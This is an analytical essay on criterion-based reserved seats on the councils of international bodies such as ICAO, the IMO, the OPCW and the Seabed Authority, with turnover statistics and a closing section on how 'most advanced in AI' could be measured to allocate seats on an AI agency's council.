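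Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat* puts Russia's vote at 87 out of 170, just over half. That share would have been enough at ICAO, where Russia ran unopposed for its seat in 2022 and 2025. But Russia faced competition at the IMO, and the seat went to a state with a far larger merchant fleet under its flag. Governments campaigned against Russia over its conduct, but the outcome is easier to reconcile with the treaty's criterion than the result at ICAO is.

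Capability does little to protect a state's seat in class (c). Denmark, home of the container line Maersk, lost its seat in the same election after nearly 25 years on the Council, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Denmark was not re-elected to the Council*.

In December 2021 the Assembly adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Council to 52 members and lengthen their terms to four years. Classes (a) and (b), the capability classes, would have twelve seats each, and class (c), the geographic class, would have 28. Two-thirds of the treaty's members, currently 118 of 176, must accept the amendment, and it was not in force when they voted in 2025. Class (c) would receive eight of the twelve new seats, so the combined share of classes (a) and (b) would fall from 50 to 46 per cent.

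### The test-ban treaty's two uses of nuclear capability

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, put capability inside a regional system. They divided a 51-member Executive Council among six regions, in the shares that the Arms Control Association sets out, and reserved at least a third of each region's places for states that meet certain criteria. Rounding each third up gives these minimum numbers:

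| Region | Seats | Minimum filled by criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 20 |

The main criterion is "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty as determined by international data". A region must also consider at least one of three others: how many of the treaty's monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring technology, and its contribution to the budget. Each region decides how to prioritize these three and must take "political and security interests" into account throughout.

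Each of the six regional groups can choose its own weights for the criteria, so the treaty does not have to set them. However, two states with identical records could fare differently because they are in different regions.

The criteria based on monitoring stations and budget payments reward states for what they contribute to the organisation, unlike the IAEA's "most advanced" criterion. Australia hosts more monitoring facilities than almost any other country, so it would benefit if its region gave priority to the station criterion.

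Nobody has yet used these rules, because the treaty has never entered into force. Article XIV requires all 44 states named in Annex 2 to ratify first, and some have not. The negotiators drew up that list by applying two criteria once. A state had to have taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, and it had to appear in either the IAEA's April 1996 directory of power reactors or its December 1995 directory of research reactors.

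The criterion let the drafters include India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out. Several governments wanted the treaty to restrain those countries' nuclear programmes. India objected strongly to a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on India's signature, and it blocked agreement in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against it.

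Each of the 44 states listed in Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it, though being listed does not give a state a seat. Eight of them have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The list names specific states, so it has become outdated. It still includes "Zaire", now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which shut down its last research reactor in 2004. It omits Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, which both started up nuclear power stations in 2020. The treaty's Council rules would reflect such changes, since they refer to data without fixing a year. For ratification, however, the drafters had a good reason to fix a year, because states could otherwise have argued at length about whether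 the condition had been met.

### Published data at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. As a rule, the states with "the most significant national chemical industry" hold 16 of the 41 places on its Executive Council:

- four of Asia's nine
- three of Africa's nine
- three of Latin America and the Caribbean's seven
- one of Eastern Europe's five
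- five of the ten for Western European and other states

The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. The industry seats are 39 per cent of the Council, the same share as the test-ban treaty's minimum.

The Convention requires the figures to come from published data but does not specify which figures count. A country that makes expensive medicines may rank high by sales and low by tonnage, while a producer of bulk fertiliser would do the opposite. The text that India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention publishes defines a plant's "production capacity" in detail, down to the test runs that establish it, but the clause on Council seats does not use that definition or any other.

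Regional groups also use the data early, when they choose their candidates. The plenary then elects the members for two-year terms. If a group has agreed on as many candidates as it has seats, nobody else has much reason to check the statistics.

In November 2023 the Eastern European group had not agreed on who should fill its three places, so Lithuania, Poland, Russia and Ukraine competed for them. Russia lost for the first time since the organisation began work in 1997. It has the largest chemical industry in the region by most measures, so it had a natural claim to the one seat that should, as a rule, go to the leading producer. The words "as a rule" allowed the voters to make an exception. Many of them accused Russia of breaking the Convention through the poisonings of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny and the use of chemical agents in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations. They are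 a more relevant ground for excluding it from this Council than anything its opponents alleged at ICAO or the IMO.

The drafters expected the balance of interests to change once the weapons were gone. A majority of the Council can therefore ask the plenary to review the Council's composition after the parties have destroyed their stocks and production plants as required. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so members may soon have to decide whether industry should count for more seats or fewer.

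### Dates, percentages and chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority has the most exact rules. Its 36-member Council consists of five groups, which an agreement of 1994 defines:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A: consumers and importers | 4 | States with more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the minerals concerned, over the last five years with statistics |
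| B: investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining |
| C: exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals from land, at least two of them developing countries that depend heavily on the income |
| D: special interests | 6 | Developing states such as the landlocked, the very populous and small islands |
| E: geography | 18 | States that give the whole Council a fair regional balance |

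Before each election the Assembly uses statistics to draw up lists of the states that meet the criteria for groups A to D. A state that belongs on several lists can represent only one group. Each group then nominates as many candidates as it has seats, so the qualifying states settle among themselves which of them will stand. If more states qualify than there are seats, members are meant to rotate.

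Group A also includes a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entered into force in November 1994, which was the United States. The original 1982 Convention had reserved a place in the same group for "the largest consumer", with no date attached. The United States had refused to sign the Convention, partly because of how the Council would take decisions, and the 1994 agreement was an attempt to bring it in. China now uses more than half of the world's refined copper and nickel, so the 1982 text would by now have given it the guaranteed place, but only the United States can ever claim the seat under the 1994 text.

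The guarantee has not achieved its purpose. The United States sat on the first Council as a provisional member, but it never ratified the Convention, and its provisional membership lapsed in 1998. The clause applies only if the state wishes to take part, so other qualifying states have filled the seat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, outside the Authority. This record and the seat the United States never took at the League are strong evidence that a reserved seat cannot by itself bring a reluctant great power into an institution.

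The same agreement made groups A, B and C each a voting "chamber", and the developing states in groups D and E a fourth. When the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance generally needs two-thirds of those voting, and it fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it. Three importers, three investors or three exporters can therefore block a decision, whereas without the chamber rule it would take 13 states in a full Council of 36.

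If the International Seabed Authority's expert commission recommends approving a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. When all four members of a four-member chamber vote, any two of them can therefore save the plan by voting against rejection.

The chambers protect a type of interest without giving any single state a veto. A large importer needs the support of two others in its group to block a decision, and it loses its claim to a place in the group if it stops importing. But a very small minority can stop a decision, and states have an incentive to choose the chamber where their vote will count most.

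Governments argued over the Authority's first Council even though the criteria for seats were exact. The Assembly first met in November 1994 but did not elect a Council until March 1996. The main obstacle was regional balance, because the regions' claims came to 37 seats on a Council of 36. Governments agreed that the regions other than Eastern Europe would take turns giving up a seat. The region that gives up a seat can send a member who may speak but not vote.

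### Did measurable wording reduce disputes?

The table orders the five bodies by their treaty wording, from the vaguest to the most measurable.

| Body | Criterion | Who decides | Data | Dispute or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | "Chief industrial importance" | Governing Body, after an impartial committee; appeal to the plenary | None in the treaty; GDP since 1983 | India won a seat in 1922 after a three-year challenge |
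| IMO | "Largest interest" in shipping services or in seaborne trade | Plenary, by secret ballot | None required | Russia lost in 2023 and 2025 |
| Test-ban treaty | Nuclear capability, monitoring and budget share | Regions designate, plenary elects | "International data", in an order each region chooses | Never used |
| OPCW | "Most significant" chemical industry, as a rule | Regions designate, plenary elects | Published data, measure unspecified | Russia lost in 2023 |
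| Seabed Authority | Percentages, rankings and a dated GDP test | Plenary lists the qualifying states, groups nominate | Trade, consumption, investment and GDP | Regions disputed their shares; the United States never took up its seat |

Measurable wording reduced one kind of dispute, over whether a particular state qualifies. No government has seriously contested which economy was the largest in 1994. When IMO members ignored a ranking by tonnage in a vote, a court could correct them.

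A criterion-based seat also limits what voters can do to an unpopular member. Russia lost its seats on the governing bodies of ICAO, the IMO and the OPCW within fourteen months, but it was still on the Seabed Authority's Council in 2025. As the largest economy in Eastern Europe, Russia is entitled to a place in group A if it wants one. Whether this is an advantage depends on the seat's purpose. The entitlement keeps a capable state inside the organisation, but it leaves the other members no lawful way to respond to that state's conduct through the election.

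Numerical criteria did little to settle disputes when several had to be weighed against each other. Even with seven measures, an index and a prominent statistician, the ILO spent three years arguing about how much weight to give farm workers and merchant ships. That dispute ended when it adopted a single measure, though members have since argued about whether the seats should exist. The Seabed Authority avoided the weighting problem by giving importers, investors and exporters separate seats, so it didn't have to compare tonnes of imports with dollars of investment.

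Its calm record deserves some caution because the Authority had no commercial mining to regulate in its first thirty years. Governments therefore had less reason to fight over its Council than over one that sets rules for every ship or aircraft in the world.

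## Do criterion-based seats change hands when capability changes?

Criterion-based seats changed hands fairly often in the early decades of the ILO and ICAO, but they rarely do now. Four holders are known to have left such seats at the IAEA and ICAO since 1975 and at the IMO since 2013, and all four departures were at least partly political.

### Entries and exits at five bodies

The table compares successive lists of holders. A state that joins the list counts as an entry, and one that leaves it counts as an exit. Russia and the Soviet Union count as one holder, as do the People's Republic of China and the Republic of China. States that take turns in one seat also count as one holder. This applies to the Nordic seat at ICAO and to two seats at the IAEA, the one Argentina and Brazil share and the fourth western European seat.

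An exit counts as displacement if another state took the seat and there is no sign that the holder's conduct was the reason. This definition is generous because the replacement was not always clearly more capable. An entry counts as enlargement if the newcomer filled an added seat.

| Reserved seats | Years observed | Number of seats | Entries | Exits | Exits per 100 renewals | Exits per 100 seat-years |
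|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, permanent | 1946–2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No renewals | 0 |
| IAEA, "most advanced" | 1957–2025 | 10, now 13 | 5: 3 enlargement, 2 political | 2: both political | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ICAO, chief importance | 1947–2025 | 8, now 10 | 9: 3 enlargement, 6 displacement | 7: 6 displacement, 1 political | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| ILO, chief industrial importance | 1919–2026 | 8, now 10 | 10: 2 enlargement, 5 displacement, 3 replacing states that had left the ILO | 8: 5 displacement, 3 withdrawal | 2.4 | 0.8 |
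| IMO, shipping services | 2013–2025 | 10 | 1: displacement and political | 1: displacement and political | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The ICAO and IMO rows use complete lists for the years shown. *IMO Assembly Elects New 40-Member Council* (Howard, 2013) gives the first IMO list, and the IMO published the later ones. The IAEA and ILO figures are minimums because they come from lists decades apart and from known changes in between. A state that gained and lost a seat between two lists may be missing.

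The ILO's criterion-based seats changed hands most between 1922 and the mid-1940s. Germany, Italy and Japan left the organisation, and by the end of that period the United States, China and the Netherlands had seats. Brazil took the Netherlands' seat in 1948. Since then, Belgium and Canada have lost their seats, and Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia now have seats.

A renewal is an occasion on which a holder's term ended and the deciding body could have dropped it. At ICAO, eight holders came up for renewal in each of the elections of 1956, 1959 and 1962, and nine in each of the next three. Ten came up in each of the eleven elections from 1974 to 2004, eleven in each of the six from 2007 to 2022, and ten in 2025. The turnover rate is therefore:

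7 exits / (3×8 + 3×9 + 11×10 + 6×11 + 10) = 7/237 ≈ 3.0 per cent

The ILO has no regular election for its industrial seats, so its rate treats each three-year term of the Governing Body as one renewal.

The IAEA Board designates members every year, while ICAO votes every three years, so rates per renewal make the IAEA look more stable than it is. The last column corrects for this by using seat-years (one seat held for one year). A class of ten seats would lose a holder about every 11 years at ICAO's rate and about every 40 years at the IAEA's.

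Turnover at ICAO fell sharply after 1974, which its average does not show. Up to 1974, holders lost six of 61 renewals, or about 10 per cent. Since then they have lost one of 176, or 0.6 per cent. Measured by seat-years, ICAO's importance class has been as stable since 1974 as the IAEA's designated seats.

### Do holders stay because they choose their successors?

Holders of criterion-based seats can evidently be secure even when they don't control the selection. All of ICAO's members elect its Council by secret ballot, and since 1974 they have replaced holders no more often than the IAEA Board has. Self-selection may help explain the IAEA Board's low turnover, because the outgoing Board chooses the holders and includes the states whose seats are up for renewal.

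A council can also drop one of its own members. The ILO's Governing Body gave the Netherlands' seat to Brazil in 1948, and the IAEA's Board replaced South Africa in 1977.

Which body decides may matter more when a seat's holder becomes unpopular. After invading Ukraine, Russia lost secret ballots at ICAO and the IMO but kept its designated seat at the IAEA. Governments may find it easier to reject a state in a secret ballot of more than 150 voters than in a council of 35 that has to keep working with it.

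Russia's case is an imperfect comparison, though, because sanctions had hurt its airlines more than its nuclear exports. Even voters who cared only about capability would have had a stronger reason to keep Russia at the IAEA than at ICAO.

### Incumbents without challengers

ICAO's records support the simpler explanation that holders keep their seats because nobody runs against them. ICAO lists every candidate since 1947, so elections with more candidates than seats can be separated from the rest.

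| Elections to ICAO's importance class | Renewals | Exits | Exits per 100 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More candidates than seats (1956, 1959, 1971, 1974) | 35 | 4 | 11.4 |
| As many candidates as seats (all others) | 202 | 3 | 1.5 |

Holders were almost eight times as likely to lose their seats when there were more candidates than seats. In the other elections, three holders lost their seats. The Netherlands stood aside in 1965, the Nordic countries stood aside in 1968, and Russia was defeated in 2022.

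The figures do not prove that more candidates would produce more turnover today. Governments probably run when they think a holder is weak, so the contested elections may have been the ones in which a holder was likely to lose anyway. The figures also cover only 35 renewals, all more than fifty years ago.

Liberia's campaigns for the IMO Council show how much it can matter which seat a state runs for. Liberia had one of the largest ship registers in the world, but for years it competed for a class (c) seat, where geography counts. News Public Trust's *For 2024-2025 Biennium* reports that Liberia won four such elections in a row from 2011 and lost in 2019. After that loss, neither Liberia nor the Marshall Islands was on the Council, though TradeWinds ranked their registers second and third in the world. The same ten states won the seats in class (a), the shipping class, in every election from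 2013 to 2021.

In 2020 Liberia decided to run for class (a), after other governments suggested it was competing in the wrong class. It won in 2023 with 132 votes to Russia's 80, according to Lloyd's List's *Russia ousted from IMO Council*.

Liberia decided to run before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Russia's opponents did not simply invent its candidacy. But Splash247's *Russia fails to win re-election to IMO Council* reports that other members encouraged Liberia's bid, and that President Zelensky urged them by video not to vote for Russia. The United States and Britain kept their seats, although their ship registers are also far smaller than Liberia's. Liberia's capability helps explain why it won, but Russia's conduct better explains why Russia lost its seat rather than another of the ten holders.

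### Vague criteria and added seats

The phrase "chief importance" in ICAO's treaty is vague, which makes a seat holder's claim hard to disprove. A government that wants Italy's or Australia's seat cannot point to a number in the treaty and demand a correction. But the vague wording cannot explain why turnover fell after 1974, because it has been the same since 1944.

Challengers have done better when they could cite a figure to support their claim, as India did at the ILO and Liberia and Panama did over the IMO's safety committee, but none of the three won just by publishing figures.

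The strongest newcomers entered through added seats. West Germany, Italy and China did so at the IAEA, as China did at ICAO, and no state has joined the IAEA's designated members by overtaking an existing one. The challengers that would have been hardest to refuse therefore didn't need to displace anyone. At the IMO, the treaty fixes the shipping class at ten, so Liberia could enter only if another state left the class.

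Making enlargement difficult puts pressure on current holders only if they can lose their seats. Adding a permanent member to the Security Council is harder than adding a seat to any of the other bodies, yet no permanent member has ever lost its place, because the Charter makes removal just as hard.

The best-supported account of ICAO combines the last two explanations. The Assembly made room for the one newcomer that was too important to leave out, and the other plausible challengers settled for seats in other classes, which carry the same vote. The IAEA's history is similar, but states do not have to nominate themselves for designation there, so it is impossible to count the challengers that did not seek it.

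### Research on flexible treaties and rising states

Political scientists have studied why governments write flexible rules and when organisations adjust to shifts in power. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treat an organisation's rules as deliberate solutions to bargaining problems. They distinguish adaptive flexibility, such as a clause that lets a state suspend an obligation in an emergency, from transformative flexibility, which lets members renegotiate the arrangement itself.

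"The Rational Design of International Institutions" predicts that states will want more flexibility when future conditions are uncertain and when members disagree sharply about how to divide the benefits. It predicts less flexibility when there are many members, because each renegotiation becomes harder. It also predicts that states that contribute more to an organisation will get more control over it. Criterion-based seats fit this reasoning well because they give capable states extra control now and can move if capability shifts in a way the founders cannot predict.

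The evidence came from case studies by other scholars in the same journal issue, on subjects including trade, aviation and military alliances. They showed that the theory could explain many real agreements, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often it holds. The theory is also mainly about why governments adopt a rule, and a rule can be flexible without seats changing hands. For example, ICAO's members could replace the whole importance class every three years, but they have removed one state since 1974.

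Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* deals more directly with what happens after the founding. It begins with the threats by Brazil and Spain to leave the League, and by the United States to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984. Lipscy argues that whether such a threat works depends on how much competition the organisation faces. In *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, an APARC interview about the book, he says that organisations in competitive policy areas "tend to adjust flexibly or collapse as states exit", while those without competitors can resist change and remain relevant.

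Lipscy mainly compares the IMF and the World Bank, which have nearly the same members and similar voting rules. A government that wants a development loan can go to regional banks or other governments, but one in a currency crisis has few alternatives to the IMF. He finds that voting shares at the Bank followed changes in economic weight more closely, and Japan rose to second place there earlier than at the Fund. The book also covers satellite communications and internet governance, and a chapter called *Policy Area Discipline* (2017) extends the argument to development institutions and regional integration projects.

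The theory fits the low recent turnover in the table. Airlines and shipowners need one set of international rules, so a state denied a reserved seat at ICAO or the IMO cannot easily join a rival body. The theory explains change within a single organisation less well. ICAO had no serious competitor before or after 1974, but its turnover fell by more than nine-tenths. Lipscy's strongest evidence also concerns voting shares, which members can adjust one percentage point at a time. A seat cannot be divided, so its current holder has much more reason to resist a change.

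Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Lipscy also studies, regularly reset each member's share of investment and votes from 1973 onward, using a formula based on how much that member used the satellites. The American share fell from a majority in the 1960s to about a quarter in the 1980s. Because the formula set the shares, no other member had to challenge the United States or vote against it.

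### Did capability itself change slowly?

A criterion can work well and still produce low turnover. If the same ten states were the most capable for fifty years, they would have kept their seats under a perfect criterion. Nuclear industries and large airlines take decades to build, so some stability is likely.

To separate slow change from protected incumbents, one would have to compare the actual holders with the holders that a measured ranking would have produced. The steps are:

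1. Choose a measure that fits the treaty's wording, such as registered tonnage for shipping.
2. Rank all the members on it before each past election or designation.
3. Count how many states drop out of the top places from one ranking to the next.
4. Compare this number with the actual exits.

Suppose a class has ten seats, and six states drop out of the top ten over thirty years. If all six also lose their seats, the criterion has worked. If only one does, the other five keep seats that the ranking would give to other states. If no state had left the top ten, slow change in capability would be enough to explain why no seats changed hands.

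Two adjustments would make the test fairer. States near the cut-off can swap places because of a shift in exchange rates or one bad year, so a drop should count only if it lasts for several elections. The ranking should also use more than one measure, because "most advanced" and "chief importance" cover several kinds of capability. The clearest evidence that incumbents are protected would be a state that fell out of the top places on every reasonable measure and kept its seat.

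Nobody appears to have tested this across these bodies, but individual cases suggest that slow change is not the whole explanation. South Korea started its first nuclear power station in 1978 and is now among the world's five largest producers of nuclear electricity, yet it was not among the IAEA's 13 designated members in 2025–26. Germany was, although it had closed its last power reactors in April 2023. Germany still enriches uranium and has strong research institutes, so its seat is defensible under a broad reading of "most advanced". South Korea's absence is harder to defend, because the country also builds reactors abroad and would rank in the top ten on most measures.

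At ICAO, Gulf and Turkish airlines have grown quickly since the 1970s, but no importance seat has changed hands as a result. The ILO determination scheduled for November 2026 is a clearer test, because the organisation has relied on GDP alone since 1983. Brazil, which has a seat, and Canada, which does not, have been close rivals for tenth place in recent years. If Canada ranks higher, the Governing Body will have to displace Brazil, change the measure or depart from its own ranking.

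## What would "most advanced in AI" measure, and which states would qualify?

The United States and China would win reserved seats under almost any definition of "most advanced in AI", based on figures published in 2026. Which states win the other seats depends on what the treaty measures. If eight seats were filled using each of four common indicators in turn, twelve states would qualify on at least one indicator, but only four would qualify on all of them.

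### Five things a treaty could measure

Two organisations publish many of the figures a deciding body could use. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks models, chips and data centres. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), relies partly on Epoch's data.

| Indicator | How often the figures change | How a state could inflate them | How a state could hide capability |
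|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | With each release | Train models to pass the tests | Keep the best model unreleased |
| Computing power | Several times a year | Announce sites that never open | Import chips through third countries |
| Chips and chip-making machines | Monthly or quarterly | Re-export other countries' goods | Report them under a broad customs code |
| Investment | Yearly | Count pledges as spending | Pay through state bodies |
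| Research talent | Yearly | Reward papers and patents by number | Restrict publication |

The quality of a country's best models is the most direct indicator because it concerns results rather than spending or hardware. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead over the best Chinese model at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. When the gap is that small, the choice of benchmark can determine which country ranks first.

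A treaty could also count models. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models from a list that Epoch selects by hand, for reasons such as a technical advance or a high number of citations. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors belongs to an institution there. A government could therefore raise its total by getting a researcher from a domestic institution onto a foreign team.

Computing power, or "compute", limits how large a model a country's developers can train and how many people can use it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An earlier Epoch AI count of chip clusters gave China 15 per cent in May 2025, but its dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity.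 The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little about China's computing infrastructure is public.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much compute China has. Analysts measure compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

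Rankings can also overstate a state's computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million for the whole world at the end of 2025, so TRG's ranking almost certainly includes unfinished sites. Under such a measure, a government could improve its chance of a seat by announcing a very large data centre shortly before the selection.

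Chip production is the most concentrated indicator. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a supply chain with very few suppliers at its critical points. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Ranking states by their control of these points would clearly identify who should fill three or four seats but give little guidance on the rest.

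Trade figures cover more countries but are a less precise measure of how advanced a country is in AI. According to The Asset's *AI rewires trade, Asia tops in related exports, US in imports*, China has 18 per cent of global trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan 12, Hong Kong 11 and Singapore 7. Much of what leaves Hong Kong and Singapore is other countries' goods in transit. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that its data count such trading hubs as suppliers, and that customs codes do not distinguish AI chips from other chips.

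Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford data. American investors got very little extra performance for 23 times the money, unless the figures miss much of what China spends. They miss at least some of it, because private investment by definition excludes government funds.

Research talent changes slowly, which would suit a council term of several years, but the data on it are patchy. The figures Stanford HAI uses on AI authors and inventors do not cover China. Patent data do, and they show that China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, but more than half of all citations to AI patents are to American ones. If seats depended on patents, governments would have a reason to grant more of them.

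Dividing any of these indicators by population also changes the ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which explains the method behind a Stanford country ranking, notes that small states such as Singapore then move up. The ILO's index also moved small states up in the 1920s. For an AI agency, totals make more sense, because a powerful model is no less dangerous when its country has more people.

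### Eight seats by four indicators

The table shows which states would fill eight seats under each of four indicators, using Stanford HAI's figures. The first three columns are for 2025 and the last is for 2024.

| Seat | Notable models | Data centres | AI authors and inventors | Papers among the 100 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States (50) | United States (5,427) | United States (220,520) | United States (46) |
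| 2 | China (30) | Germany (529) | China (no figure) | China (41) |
| 3 | South Korea (5) | Britain (523) | India (50,460) | Australia (14) |
| 4 | Britain (1) | China (449) | Germany (48,520) | Britain (9) |
| 5 | Canada (1) | Canada (337) | Britain (34,370) | Germany (8) |
| 6 | France (1) | France (322) | Canada (31,450) | Switzerland (7) |
| 7 | No clear holder | Australia (314) | France (18,820) | Singapore (6) |
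| 8 | No clear holder | Netherlands (298) | Australia (14,540) | Canada (5) |

China's seat in the third column is assumed. Its researchers contributed to 41 of the 100 most cited papers, so it surely has more AI authors than Australia. Hong Kong, which the AI Index lists separately, has no seat of its own here because it is part of China.

The United States, China, Britain and Canada would qualify for a seat under every indicator in the table. Germany, France and Australia would qualify under three, and South Korea, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore under only one each. South Korea would qualify only if the treaty counted models, and India only if it counted people.

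Britain and Canada are much less secure than their four seats suggest. Each had one notable model in 2025, the same as France, and Canada beat India to the last seat for papers by one paper. The ranking by models has no clear winners after South Korea, so an eight-seat class would have to separate states with one model from states with none.

The data-centre column is the least reliable. Stanford HAI cautions that the number of centres does not show their size, capacity or use. Germany has the second-highest number, but Epoch AI describes its part in AI computing as marginal. A ranking by actual compute would look quite different. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites an Epoch estimate that places the European Union third, followed by Norway and Japan, neither of which appears in the table.

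Shares of compute also drop steeply after the first two states. If the United States has 72 per cent and China 10, all other countries share the remaining 18. A threshold of 5 per cent, instead of a ranking, would probably admit only those two. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch data, puts even the EU as a whole below that level.

### What the weights decide

A treaty could combine the four indicators into one score, as the ILO once did for industry, but its members would then have to agree on how much weight to give each indicator. The IAEA's experts never managed to agree on weights.

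In this example, first place on an indicator earns eight points, second place seven, and so on down to one for eighth place. The three states that tie on models split the points for their places equally, so each gets four. "Industry weights" double the points for models and data centres, and "research weights" double the points for authors and papers.

| State | Industry weights: points (rank) | Research weights: points (rank) |
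|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 (1) | 48 (1) |
| China | 38 (2) | 40 (2) |
| Britain | 29 (3) | 28 (3) |
| Germany | 23 (4) | 25 (4) |
| Canada | 20 (5) | 16 (5=) |
| France | 16 (6) | 11 (8) |
| South Korea | 12 (7) | 6 (9=) |
| Australia | 11 (8) | 16 (5=) |
| India | 6 (9) | 12 (7) |

Seven states keep their seats under both sets of weights. The eighth seat goes to South Korea under industry weights and to India under research weights. With equal weights, the two tie at six points each. If the treaty left out data centres, the weakest of the four measures, and weighted the other three equally, France would join the tie and three states would compete for two seats.

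Combining the indicators therefore makes most of the list more stable, but whoever sets the weights still decides the last place. It also hides the larger choice of which indicators to include. None of the four measures chip production. Adding it would help South Korea and Japan, and strengthen the Netherlands' case because of ASML.

Which states qualify can depend heavily on the indicators chosen. Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*, for example, combines a wide set of indicators, including education, policy and public opinion, and lets users change the weights. AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* lists the tool's top eight for 2025 as the United States, China, India, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Canada was tenth, and Germany, France and Australia were outside the top ten.

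The United Arab Emirates ranked eighth with a score of 16.06 out of 100, and Japan ranked ninth with 16.04. A difference of 0.02 points could not justify giving a seat to one country over the other, particularly when some of the inputs are survey answers and counts of laws. The tool suits researchers because they can try several sets of weights, but a treaty has to settle on one set.

### A three-year term and a nine-month doubling

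Members of ICAO's Council serve three-year terms, and AI rankings can change a lot in that time. A council with the same term, elected on benchmark scores in May 2023, would have reflected a large American lead over China. It would still have been in its first term in April 2026, when The Next Web reported figures showing that the lead had almost disappeared.

Compute is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Three years contain four such doublings:

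2⁴ = 16

If that pace continued, the chips sold in the last quarter of a term would have 16 times the power of those sold in the last quarter before it began. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's total stock of compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew by 4.6, nearly twice as much. A state with 2 per cent of the world's compute that added nothing for three years would end with about a tenth of one per cent:

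2 / 2.6³ ≈ 0.11

A small state could also rise quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates, about a sixth of the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI reports worldwide at the end of 2025. The Emirates' share would be smaller by the time the sites opened, because other countries are building too, but it could still be enough for a seat.

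Construction delays can also change the order. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries by how competitive they are as places to build data centres, with construction speed as the most important factor. The United States and the Emirates lead. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would raise India from fifth to second. The ranking measures prospects, so it is of little use for judging who is most advanced now, but capacity will follow it within a few years if the projects go ahead.

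Fast growth does not always change the ranking, however. Two countries' models can both improve tenfold while the same country stays ahead by the same amount of time. The United States has topped Stanford's composite every year since 2018, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, and China is securely second on most measures.

Ranks in the middle of the list change much more. In Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), Britain was third and France sixth. A year later, Britain was fifth and France had left the top ten. France's fall probably reflects small differences between scores, or changes in the data, more than a real decline in its AI industry.

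A council that chose members every three years would therefore seldom be wrong about the top two states, but its choice of the others would often be out of date. Publication delays make this worse, because a council elected in late 2026 on the figures in the table above would rely partly on papers from 2024, which would be five years old when its term ended.

### When companies hold the capability

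Governments own little of what these indicators measure. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Companies alone produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That is 7 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

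A state gets a seat on a regulator's council partly because it can make the regulated industry obey. Export controls show that governments have this power over AI hardware. The United States, for example, has restricted private companies' sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A seat for the United States could therefore be justified even though its government does not itself possess the technology.

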